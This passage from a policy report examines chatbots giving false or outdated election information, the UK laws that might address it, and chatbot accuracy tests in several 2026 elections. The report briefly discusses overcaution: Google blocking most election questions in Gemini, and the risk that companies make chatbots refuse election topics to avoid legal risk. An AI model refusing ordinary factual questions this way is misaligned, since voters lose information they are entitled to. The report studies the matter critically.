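The Electoral Commission has asked for the candidate offence to be updated. Full Fact says it is unclear whether the offence covers AI-generated or manipulated content, and notes in its briefing on political deepfakes that the wording comes from the age of print. Making clear that a fake video counts as a "statement" would help against deepfakes, but it would make no difference to the expenses story because plain text is clearly a statement already. Parliament would have to remove or weaken the purpose requirement for the offence to cover an ordinary chatbot answer. Doing so for everyone would also criminalise honest mistakes by volunteers and journalists, so a new duty on companies would be better.

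### Defamation

Defamation avoids this difficulty because a candidate who sues does not have to prove that anyone meant to cause harm. Mortimer also points out that the company that runs ChatGPT is easy to identify, whereas the victim of a deepfake may have to bring a costly case against an anonymous account.

The candidate would still have to show that the statement reached someone else and that it caused, or was likely to cause, serious harm to the candidate's reputation. Both Scottish and English law set this threshold. If one voter read the expenses story and told nobody, a court would probably find that the harm was not serious. The case would be much stronger if the chatbot had given the story to a thousand voters in a marginal constituency, but the candidate would need the company's records to prove that it had.

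Candidates could question the chatbots, but the answers would be weak evidence of what other people had seen, because a chatbot may tell the story once and never again, or change the sum from £4,000 to £9,000. The company could also argue that its warnings about mistakes made readers less likely to believe the story. The case would take far longer than a campaign, so a candidate who won damages could not recover the votes lost because of the story.

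Demos's proposal to establish liability would settle who is responsible for a chatbot's words. But to find out that a false story exists, or how many people have read it, candidates would still need the kind of access to data that Demos wants for researchers.

Defamation law does not cover most of the other errors in the Demos test. The candidate Replika invented has no reputation to damage, and a wrong polling day or false advice about photo ID makes no allegation about anyone. The offence of undue influence can apply to deliberate attempts to deceive people about how an election is run, but a chatbot mixing up the English and Scottish rules is not such an attempt.

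### The government's answer on chatbots

Two months before Demos reported, while the Crime and Policing Bill was going through Parliament, ministers proposed letting the secretary of state make regulations to bring chatbots under the Online Safety Act. In a debate on 18 March 2026, the minister asked the House of Lords for "breathing space" to consult first and get the rules right, and said that Parliament could still reject the regulations.

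Baroness Kidron, an independent peer who campaigns for children's safety online, thought the government's amendment far too vague. According to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), she objected that it did not define a chatbot and dealt only with illegal content. Its wording was broad enough to include any internet service that could generate AI content, but she said officials had told her they intended to narrow it later and could not guarantee that the final rules would cover generative AI or search.

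Her own amendment would have made it an offence to supply a chatbot that promoted terrorism, threatened national security or encouraged activity that endangered the public. Supplying a chatbot without first assessing these risks would also have been an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison. De Wolfe reports in *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots* that the Lords voted for the amendment.

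The bill became law on 29 April. Law firms summarise the new offences differently. Clyde & Co describes an offence of developing or supplying chatbots that generate certain prohibited content, while Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* lists offences covering tools that produce sexual images of children or intimate images of people. Neither firm's description would cover a false story about a candidate's expenses, nor would Kidron's amendment.

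The new power to make regulations matters more for elections, because it could settle whether a service such as Replika is covered. According to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026), chatbots were set to come under the rules on illegal content. In *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*, Stephenson Harwood expects ministers to use the power to amend the Online Safety Act, with particular attention to children.

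Regulations of this sort would still do little about the errors Demos found, because they would bring more chatbots under the Act without changing the content it covers. Advice to bring photo ID to a Scottish polling station would remain legal, and the expenses story would still fall outside the Act because there was no purpose behind it. To deal with election errors, the government would have to change the kinds of content the Act covers, a step ministers avoided when they dropped the rules on "legal but harmful" material in 2022.

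### The deepfake pilot

In April 2026 the Commission began a separate experiment, using software to look for deepfake video and audio in England, Scotland and Wales, with help from an innovation unit in the Home Office. The Commission said the software looked for material that could mislead people about how to vote or that falsely depicted candidates, such as a fake announcement that someone had withdrawn.

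At the May hearing, Sam Stockwell of the Alan Turing Institute told the committee that the Commission's early results showed ten posts of concern out of about 900,000. By October, Rangarajan put the total at about three million posts, still with ten serious cases. The pilot ran until June, so the higher total may include posts from after the hearing. It would not be surprising if those later posts added no more cases, since the election was over.

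Stockwell called this a low volume of very high-risk material, which is a reasonable description because one convincing video can reach millions of people in a day. Ball reports that the Commission aims to warn a candidate within three hours of a deepfake appearing, because one takes about that long to go viral. The Commission does not try to identify who made the video, which could take weeks or months.

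The Commission can ask a platform to remove a post but cannot order it to. The Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026) noted in January that the Commission was seeking legal powers to force removals. Explaining why it might need them, Moores told MPs that the Commission had asked X to remove an account spreading a lot of election misinformation, and that X had refused because the account did not break its rules. She added that X was within its rights.

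Neither the software nor a power to order removals would help with the expenses story. The software has no access to private conversations, and there is no post to remove because the chatbot generates a new answer each time. Deleting one conversation would not stop the chatbot from repeating the story to the next voter.

To monitor chatbots, the Commission would have to question them regularly, as Demos and Full Fact have done, or get information from the companies. Regular questioning is cheap and does not invade anyone's privacy, but it shows only what chatbots told the testers. Company records would show how many voters asked about a candidate and what answers they received, though a regulator should not be able to browse private political conversations. Totals and anonymous samples would be enough for most purposes.

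The Commission currently cannot require documents or information outside a formal investigation, according to Full Fact. Labour MP Emily Darlington tabled an amendment to the Representation of the People Bill to change that. Rangarajan doubts whether the Commission is the right body to monitor social media on a large scale, and has said others could do it better.

### The Representation of the People Bill

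The government's elections bill, which had been before Parliament since early 2026, seemed the obvious place for new rules. When MPs first debated it in March, several from different parties asked for more action on misinformation, and a minister agreed that the issue "needs to be addressed more forcefully". In a policy paper the previous July, the government had called misinformation a threat to democracy and proposed a code of conduct to keep campaigns honest, but it left the code out of the bill.

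The bill is broad. Its long title, which Parallel Parliament's *Representation of the People Bill 2024-26* reproduces, includes votes at 16, registration, donations, electronic campaign material and election offences. It does not mention regulation of online services, and this omission proved decisive.

Amendments to a bill must fit within its scope, and in the Commons the Public Bill Office advises on whether they do. Full Fact describes two that failed. One would have required large platforms and search services to improve their users' media literacy, for example by labelling AI-generated material and directing people to authoritative sources. The other, from the Online Safety Act Network, would have required Ofcom to write a code of practice on the online abuse of candidates. The office advised that the bill was about elections and the work of the Electoral Commission, so amendments to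 it could not change the Online Safety Act or give Ofcom new responsibilities.

MPs therefore could not debate either amendment. The ruling was also a serious obstacle to accuracy duties for chatbots, because the most natural place for those duties would be the Online Safety Act, with Ofcom enforcing them. Full Fact had drafted a broader amendment on risks to elections but expected the same result.

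Amendments closer to traditional election law did get onto the list. Darlington and Lisa Smart, a Liberal Democrat, each proposed requiring campaigners to label AI-generated political content. Others concerned a public library of political adverts and a procedure for warning voters about serious incidents. These were sensible responses to deepfakes and misleading adverts, but none would have affected the answers in the Demos test, because an AI company answering a voter's question is not a campaigner.

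The bill had not passed when the parliamentary session ended, and the government reintroduced it on 14 May, according to UK Parliament's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026). Hansard's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026) records that when the Commons returned to it on 2 September, MPs first considered a government clause to stop parties accepting donations in cryptocurrency. Florence Eshalomi, the minister who moved the clause, had chaired the committee hearing on misinformation in May, where she said that fines would be "peanuts" to social media companies unless their directors were personally liable.

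The Lords received the bill the next day and gave it a second reading on 14 September after several hours of debate, according to *The Representation of the People Bill* (2026), a post on the local blog The Cambridge Town Owl. By late November peers were working through it in committee. In *Loose ends*, Picton and Hawley (2026) counted almost 300 government amendments, one of them five pages long. The Commission was also giving evidence to MPs that week. Rangarajan welcomed the bill but wanted stronger rules on political finance, and worried that there was little time to train parties and volunteers in the new rules. Picton and Hawley were writing for Spotlight on Corruption, which campaigns on political money, so their account concentrates on that part of the evidence.

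A Lords amendment from Lord Doyle suggests that the limits on the bill's scope are not completely rigid. It would extend the ban on political advertising from television and radio to services such as YouTube and smart speakers. UK Parliament's *Amendment 223 to Representation of the People Bill* would require Ofcom to enforce the ban, although the Commons office had advised that the bill could not give Ofcom new responsibilities. Perhaps the difference is that the amendment concerns political advertising, a traditional subject of election law. It would not apply to ordinary chatbot answers, and peers had not yet considered it in late November.

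On 1 December, Mortimer reported that the government had rejected calls from peers to ban deepfakes of politicians. Ministers argued that there was no "reliable" way to tell whether content is AI-generated. This is a fair objection to a ban, since someone might share a fake in good faith, and a genuine but embarrassing recording might be removed as a fake. But it does not apply to duties for chatbots, because users already know that ChatGPT's answers come from AI and can check what they say about polling day on the Commission's website.

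At the start of December the bill was still before the Lords. Even if peers add a provision on AI to the candidate offence, it may not apply to the next Scottish Parliament election, because Holyrood makes most of the rules for its own elections. Westminster makes the law on online services, so a duty on AI companies in the Online Safety Act could cover every election in the UK.

### Free speech

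Moores, who wants more regulation, warned MPs that tackling AI-generated misinformation carries "huge risks to free speech". Hanno Fenech of the Center for Countering Digital Hate recalled that the same fear had shaped the Online Safety Act. Politicians were fairly comfortable requiring companies to have a system for dealing with a risk, but much less comfortable telling them what content to allow.

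Full Fact's draft amendment would require the largest platforms and search services to assess each year whether they pose risks to elections or public debate, and to take proportionate measures against those risks. They would not have to decide whether any particular item was accurate. Phoebe Arnold of Full Fact told the committee that platforms already have to tackle misinformation in the EU. The draft's weakness is that it might miss a chatbot that is neither a large platform nor a search service, though it would probably cover AI Overviews.

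Rules for chatbots also raise a different free-speech problem from rules for social media. Removing a post silences its author, whereas correcting a chatbot's answer about polling day does not stop any voter or candidate from speaking. The risk is to users, who have an interest in getting information and would lose it if companies responded to the law by making their chatbots refuse to discuss elections.

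This is a realistic danger. Google blocked most election questions in Gemini for more than a year, though no law required it to. At the hearing, Arnold mentioned that Meta and others had pulled out of political advertising in the EU after new rules there. A company that earns little from British election questions might decide they are not worth the legal risk.

The scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests of language models helps to show when this would happen, because legal liability acts like a larger penalty for errors. With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, a chatbot should answer only when it is more than 75% sure, which would stop it inventing scandals. With a penalty of 99 points, it should answer only when it is more than 99% sure, and voters would lose many correct answers along with the wrong ones. The penalty should be higher for an accusation against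 a candidate than for a summary of a party's housing policy.

The objection to official control of political speech applies most strongly to Moores's proposed limits on bias. Someone would have to decide what counts as a neutral answer about immigration or Scottish independence. The government of the day has an obvious interest in that decision, and the Commission does not want to judge rival claims. A ban on voting advice would be easier to apply, but it would also forbid good advice.

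Procedural facts are at the other extreme, because the polling date, the registration deadline and the ID rules each have one correct answer, which an official body has already published. A duty to get these right would have dealt with some of the most damaging errors in the Demos test while restricting free speech very little.

### What companies could comply with

A duty to take reasonable steps is more practical than a law that punishes every wrong answer, because no company can promise that a language model will never make a mistake. A service with an error rate of 1%, far better than any of the chatbots in the Demos test, would still give 10,000 wrong answers to a million questions about an election. The company could obey the stricter law only by refusing to answer. Under a duty to take reasonable steps, a company could test its free product on questions about procedure before each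 election, correct the errors, and link to the official page whenever someone asks how to vote. Google's plan to use official data for American voters in 2026 shows that a large company can do this.

A service with users everywhere has to deal with hundreds of elections a year, many with rules in languages its staff can't read. Britain could reasonably ask a company with millions of British users to do this work, but a start-up with a few thousand might leave the country instead. It is also unclear who is responsible when one company builds a chatbot on another's model. The model's developer can reduce its tendency to invent things, but only the company that runs the chatbot can add an official link to its answers.

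Allegations of scandal are harder to handle than election procedure, because there is no official record of which ones are true. A company could still instruct its chatbot not to accuse a candidate of misconduct without citing a reliable source, and test whether the instruction works. This would have stopped the invented expenses story if the company had also checked that the source existed and supported the claim. It would have been less effective against the false statement that the SNP investigation was still going on, because a chatbot could have cited a genuine but old article.

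Giving researchers access poses fewer practical problems. Fenech told the committee that a data law Parliament passed in 2025 lets ministers give researchers access to information from online services, but that ministers had not yet used this power. Even a record of which version of a chatbot free users had on a given day, and whether it searched the web, would have resolved most of OpenAI's dispute with Demos.

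The witnesses gave several reasons for the government's caution. Moores mentioned the power of the companies, a lack of agreed solutions, and seven years of debate about protecting children online that had left little room for other issues. Arnold pointed to the government's hopes for economic growth from AI and data centres, and noted that its latest programme contained no AI bill. Moores expected Parliament to act quickly only after a crisis, such as a deepfake that changed a result. Chatbot errors are unlikely to cause such a crisis, because each voter sees a different answer and most never discover that it was wrong.

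## Tests in other elections during 2026

Besides the BBC's test in Wales, researchers tested chatbots before elections in Hungary, Quebec and the United States in 2026. Every test found problems, but the rankings of the chatbots varied widely. ChatGPT, which made errors in almost half its answers about Scotland, was usually among the most accurate in the American tests. Grok, the best of the four chatbots in Scotland, did worst in the largest American test.

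### How to vote in ten American states

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, ran the most detailed test of how chatbots answer questions about voting procedure. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) questioned six models in mid-June, before the US midterm elections of 3 November: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark. These were the default models for free users, and the researchers turned on web search.

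For each of ten states, the researchers wrote 15 ordinary questions, such as "Can I vote by mail in Ohio?", and five leading ones that assumed something false or disputed. They asked every question in both English and Spanish and collected 2,400 responses. They prepared a full answer to each ordinary question from official sources. They then used a language model to look for discrepancies, and seven analysts classified the responses by hand.

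In English, 71% of the responses to ordinary questions were accurate and complete. Another 16% were incomplete: the main answer was right, but a voter who followed it could still miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected. About 6% were outdated and 6% were wrong for some other reason. GPT-5.5 gave an accurate and complete answer 89% of the time and Gemini 84%, while the other four models scored between 61% and 66%. Each model answered 150 of these questions in English, so GPT-5.5 beat Gemini by only about eight answers. That difference could be due to chance, but the gap between those two and the other models is too big to be.

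The researchers chose states with recent changes in the law, court cases or a history of disputes, so the national error rate was probably lower. Among the ten states, the share of outdated or inaccurate responses ranged from 7% in Georgia to 28% in Ohio.

Many of the worst results involved a rule that had recently changed. For example, Arizona voters have a few days to fix the problem if the signature on their postal ballot doesn't match the one on file. Every model except Gemini gave the old deadline of five business days after the election. The 2026 deadline was five calendar days after the election, on Sunday 8 November, so a voter who relied on the old rule could have waited until Tuesday 10 November and lost their vote.

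Other outdated answers were less dangerous. Several models gave the old rule that the witness to a Minnesota absentee ballot must be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary. Since 2024, any adult US citizen can be the witness. A voter who believed the old rule would have gone to unnecessary trouble to find a witness, but the ballot would still have counted.

Chatbots also sometimes left out a rule that they could explain when asked directly. Utah asks postal voters for a four-digit identification number, but in 2026 officials could check the signature instead if the number was missing. When the researchers asked about this directly, 10 of 12 responses explained the alternative, compared with only 4 of 36 responses to three broader questions about postal voting. A voter who has never heard of the rule will not know to ask about it.

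Every model was less accurate in Spanish than in English. In Spanish, 55% of responses were accurate and complete, and 18% were outdated or wrong, compared with 12% in English. Most of the difference came from omissions. For "Can I vote by mail?", 42% of Spanish responses were complete, 35 percentage points lower than in English. Answers were about the same length in both languages, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

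The models handled leading questions much better. They rejected the false or misleading claim in 91% of English responses and 89% of Spanish ones, and endorsed it in only 11 of 600 responses. Journalists and fact-checkers have written at length about claims of fraud in the 2020 American election, but not about an expenses scandal that a chatbot has just invented. This may explain why the results differ from those in Scotland, where chatbots invented scandals, possibly also in response to leading questions. De la Fuente and colleagues warn that their result may not hold for new or very local claims.

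ISD concluded that the outdated and inaccurate English answers, 12% of the total, could have misled voters and affected their ability to vote. This conclusion probably overstates the danger a little, because it covers mistakes like the one about Minnesota witnesses.

The researchers collected these responses more than four months before polling day, and companies may have adjusted their products as it approached. Each model answered each question only once. Meta offers no developer interface similar to the others, so analysts typed the questions into its chatbot by hand, and Muse Spark's scores are not directly comparable with the rest.

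### Who is standing

ISD did not ask about candidates, who were the subject of many of the errors in Scotland. *AI and Elections* (2026), by the American elections organisation States United, covers candidates as well as the kind of question ISD asked. States United tested ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries twice. In September and October 2025 it collected 497 responses about six states and found factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's and 6.9% of Google's. In January and February 2026 it collected 402 responses, nearly all about three of those states, and found no errors.

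The absence of factual errors is less impressive for Google than for ChatGPT. Around 2 February, Google began to answer many election questions with only a list of links, which can hardly contain a factual error. All 79 responses collected through one of the two Google set-ups took this form. The researchers asked Google's AI why the format had changed, and its response included accuracy and money among the reasons. This is weak evidence about Google's motives, since a model can produce a plausible explanation without any information about the company's decisions.

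The published percentages imply that ChatGPT gave about 160 responses in the second round. If a service makes no errors in n independent answers, its true error rate is probably below about 3/n, which is 1.9% for 160 answers. The free version of ChatGPT was therefore very accurate on these questions less than two months before the Demos test.

ChatGPT was much less thorough about candidates. When States United asked who was running for governor, 88.9% of ChatGPT's lists left out at least one candidate. The figure was 35.7% for attorney general and 28.6% for secretary of state. Arizona was the hardest state, with at least nine declared candidates for governor and more still filing papers. None of these incomplete lists counted as an error, because the people named were real candidates.

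Whether that is fair depends on what the voter wants. Leaving out a candidate with little chance doesn't matter to someone deciding between two well-known ones, but it misleads someone who wants to see the whole field, especially if the answer doesn't say that the list may be incomplete. An official list would solve the problem, but the chatbots hardly ever linked to a state election website, while ChatGPT's answers about governors contained an average of 5.6 links to Wikipedia.

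Chatbots therefore answer questions about voting procedure better than questions about candidates, as the BBC also found in Wales. But the American tests show that they can get procedure wrong too. A chatbot can explain a long-established voting system very well and still give last year's deadline. Accuracy seems to depend more on how recently a fact changed and how many current pages mention it than on whether it concerns a rule or a person.

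### Questions about political news

Forum AI, an American start-up, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok on a much wider range of questions. Its *Introducing NewsBench* describes 3,136 prompts about politics, foreign affairs, the economy, health, education and consumer matters. About 30% of the 12,542 responses contained at least one factual error. ChatGPT had the lowest error rate at 9%, followed by Gemini at 25%, Claude at 41% and Grok at 43%.

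The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), a Bloomberg story published in May, gives a higher rate for elections, nearly 36% for all four chatbots together and nearly 52% for Grok. The questions were very different from those in the Demos test, although the results look similar. The topics that Forum AI considered relevant to voters included Iran, the economy and public opinion as well as election procedure.

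Forum AI claimed that 90% of the answers about elections were flawed, counting political bias and poor sources as well as factual errors. Since about 36% of the answers contained a factual error, some 54% must have failed on bias or sources alone. A factually correct answer that leans to one side, or cites a Chinese state newspaper for a point about American government, is a legitimate concern, but it will not mislead voters about when to vote.

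AI judges marked the answers. Forum AI adjusted them until they agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time, which is good enough to show that ChatGPT made far fewer errors than Grok. But the judges still disagreed with the experts 14% of the time, which is more than ChatGPT's error rate of 9%, so the 9% figure could be quite inaccurate. Forum AI also has a commercial interest in the demand for independent evaluation. Its chief executive, Campbell Brown, a former head of news partnerships at Meta, argues that companies outside the AI industry should do this work.

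Anthropic told Bloomberg that it would welcome reviewing the data and that it trains Claude to be even-handed. The other three companies did not comment. Anthropic's request is reasonable, because Claude had the best average score for source quality but still made errors in four answers out of ten. In one, it misread an NPR report and attributed two quotations from Adelita Grijalva to Raúl Grijalva, a congressman who had died months earlier.

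Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) found much better results on recent news. Over 14 days in February, they tested six models with 2,100 questions based on that day's reporting by six BBC regional services, including Arabic and Turkish. The best models got more than 90% right, though some of the events had been reported only hours before. The questions were multiple-choice, so a model had to recognise the correct fact. In Forum AI's test, a model had to write a whole answer, which failed if it contained a single wrong date or quotation.

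### Which party to choose in Hungary and Quebec

The Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) examined which parties ChatGPT and Gemini recommended during the campaign for Hungary's parliamentary election of 12 April. It used sets of political opinions that each matched one party's positions, as defined by the creators of Voksmonitor, a Hungarian voting advice tool. This is a better design than the BBC's floating voters because each set has an expected answer, the matching party, though a critic could still dispute how Voksmonitor had classified the parties.

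Liberties concluded that neither chatbot gave reliable advice. According to GMX's *AI chatbots give 'inaccurate and unreliable' voting advice*, the chatbots often recommended the wrong party, and sometimes one that was not standing. Gemini did recommend Fidesz, then the governing party, when given opinions that matched the party's.

A smaller test published by EDMO, the European Digital Media Observatory, used leading questions instead. In one, the user asked whom to vote for if they didn't want Brussels to take away two extra monthly pension payments, a theme of the Fidesz campaign. ChatGPT and Copilot repeated none of the inaccurate Fidesz claims, Grok repeated some, and Gemini reinforced the error in half the cases. Gemini was also one of the two models that hedged most often on false claims in ISD's American test, which suggests a real weakness.

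Quebec voted on 5 October. Three days later, McGill University researchers Aengus Bridgman and Taylor Owen gave evidence to a committee of Canadian MPs. The Canadian Press' *Many Quebec voters got false election information from chatbot, MPs hear* (2026) reports their estimate that 40% of Quebec voters had asked chatbots for election information. In the last three weeks of the campaign, 39% of ChatGPT's voting advice came from a hobby website it found when it searched, which had been built with AI and was full of errors.

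Nobody had planned this. Almost all Quebec newsrooms had blocked AI companies from collecting their articles, because they want payment and control over how their work is used, so the chatbots used the sources that were left. Owen said that the website's author, the publishers and the chatbots' design were not necessarily at fault, but that many people had probably received false information. Blaine Calkins, a Conservative MP, asked what someone could achieve by doing the same thing on purpose.

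The 39% describes where the advice came from. It is not an error rate, because some of the advice based on the site may have been correct and some of the other advice may have been wrong. Even so, the Quebec case weakens the idea that web search will fix the errors found in Scotland. Search helps where official or journalistic pages are available, as in ISD's test, but in Quebec it gave a bad website a large audience.

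Bridgman also told the committee that ChatGPT had recommended a party one day and declined to do so the next, a change that a one-day test would have missed. Bridgman attributed poor answers to companies trying to minimise the work a chatbot does for each question, and proposed making chatbots do more work on questions about democracy, as they already do for some safety issues.

### Comparing the methods

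The table compares these tests with the one in Scotland. A dash means that a setting is unclear or a rate cannot be calculated.

| Test and election | Date of test | Services | Free or paid | Web search | Questions | Counted as an error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demos, Scotland | 27 March 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Replika, AI Overviews | Free | Left to the service | Voting and local candidates | Any factual error | 34.1% |
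| States United, US | Sept–Oct 2025, then Jan–Feb 2026 | ChatGPT, Google AI | Free | On | Voting and candidates for state office | A false claim, but not an incomplete list | 7–8%, then 0% |
| Liberties, Hungary | Campaign before 12 April 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini | – | – | Party to match a set of opinions | Wrong party | – |
| EDMO, Hungary | A few days before 12 April 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Grok | – | – | Leading questions based on campaign messages | Repeating an inaccurate Fidesz claim | None for ChatGPT and Copilot, half of the cases for Gemini |
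| Forum AI, US | Several months to May 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok | – | On | Elections, as part of a wider news test | Any factual error | Nearly 36% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, US | June 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok, DeepSeek, Meta AI | Free models, mostly through APIs | On | Voting procedure | Outdated or inaccurate | 12% in English, 18% in Spanish |
| McGill researchers, Quebec | Sept–Oct 2026 | ChatGPT and others | – | On | Election information and voting advice | Sources, not errors | – |

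The definition of an error alone can change an error rate nearly threefold, so the gap between the two tests does not show that chatbots were that much less reliable in Scotland than in ISD's ten states. The error rate for ISD's English responses is 6% if only inaccurate ones count, 12% if outdated ones are added and 29% if incomplete ones are added too. The 12% is the closest to what Demos measured, since an outdated statement is false and an incomplete one may not be.

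The choice of questions matters as much. Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* reports that Forum AI found an error rate of 26% on questions whose answers rarely change and 44% on breaking news. If those were the only two kinds of question, an overall rate of 30% means that about a fifth were about breaking news. If half had been, the same chatbots would have had an error rate of 35% without being any less reliable.

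Another difference is that ISD used developer interfaces for five of its six models, while Demos used the products themselves. An app's safeguards could make its answers better than those in ISD's test. Its answers could also be worse, because ISD made web search available for every question and a free app may answer without searching.

### ChatGPT and Grok change places

These differences explain why error rates are higher in one test than another, but not why the services rank differently. A stricter definition of an error should raise the rates of both ChatGPT and Grok, yet Grok's rate was 37 percentage points lower than ChatGPT's in the Scottish test and 34 points higher in Forum AI's test.

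Neither gap is likely to be due to chance, so something probably affected one service more than the other. OpenAI complained that Demos used an old version of ChatGPT, which is an obvious possible explanation. GPT-5.5, the model that ISD tested in June, answered American election questions very well. But States United had found no errors in the free version in January and February. Unless that version got worse before 27 March, its age alone cannot explain the result in Scotland.

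A more promising explanation is that ChatGPT often answered without searching the web. In ISD's test, only a third of the responses without any citations were complete, probably because the model had not searched. If ChatGPT failed on 11% of the Scottish questions when it searched, as GPT-5.5 did in ISD's English test, and on two-thirds when it did not, it would have had to skip the search for about 63% of the questions to reach its error rate of 46%. That is possible, but the real share would have to be even higher, because ISD's failures include omissions that Demos would not have counted.

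The subject of the questions probably explains much of the remaining difference. American election offices publish detailed guidance, and government sites supplied 95% of GPT-5.5's citations on procedure. Demos asked about local candidates and their scandals, for which there may be no official page to cite. ChatGPT's incomplete lists of American candidates support this explanation. States United gave it an excellent score, which would have been much worse if missing names had counted as errors.

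None of this explains why Grok did so well on the same Scottish questions. Grok never cited X when ISD tested it in June, which is evidence against the idea that it did well by finding local candidates' own posts there. It may have searched more often that day, or the version tested may have suited the questions. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same versions of both services the Scottish and American questions, with the same search settings.

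Claude's results are more consistent. In Forum AI's test, 41% of its answers contained errors, and in ISD's test, 36% of its English answers were incomplete, outdated or wrong. The tests used different questions and definitions, so together they are better evidence of a weakness than either is alone.

### Whether newer models do better

Chatbots have become much better at questions about voting since early 2024, when American election officials and experts judged half of the answers from five models inaccurate. None of the 2026 tests of voting procedure found a share of inaccurate answers close to that. Part of the improvement comes from web search, which the 2024 test did not use.

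Progress within 2026 is harder to see. The error rates States United found fell to zero between the autumn of 2025 and February 2026, but its second round covered fewer states, and many of Google's answers had become lists of links. ISD's 12% in June shows that newer models had not solved the problem less than five months before a national election. Because ISD used different questions, states and models, its result doesn't show that accuracy fell after February.

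de la Fuente and colleagues noticed that the more expensive models gave better answers. A response from GPT-5.5 cost about 17.5 cents and one from DeepSeek less than two, and across both languages 86% and 51% of their answers were complete. The researchers infer that people who don't pay for a subscription are more likely to get bad guidance. Their data do not really support this, because every model in the test was the one its company gave to free users, including GPT-5.5. A fair comparison would put the same questions to the free and paid versions of one chatbot.

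Access to better data may matter more than improvements to the models. According to the newsletter Anchor Change, OpenAI arranged for ChatGPT to start using information on registration, deadlines and polling places from Democracy Works, a non-partisan American organisation, in the autumn of 2026. ISD's test in June was too early to measure the effect. The arrangement covers elections in the United States, so it would not have helped a voter in Scotland.
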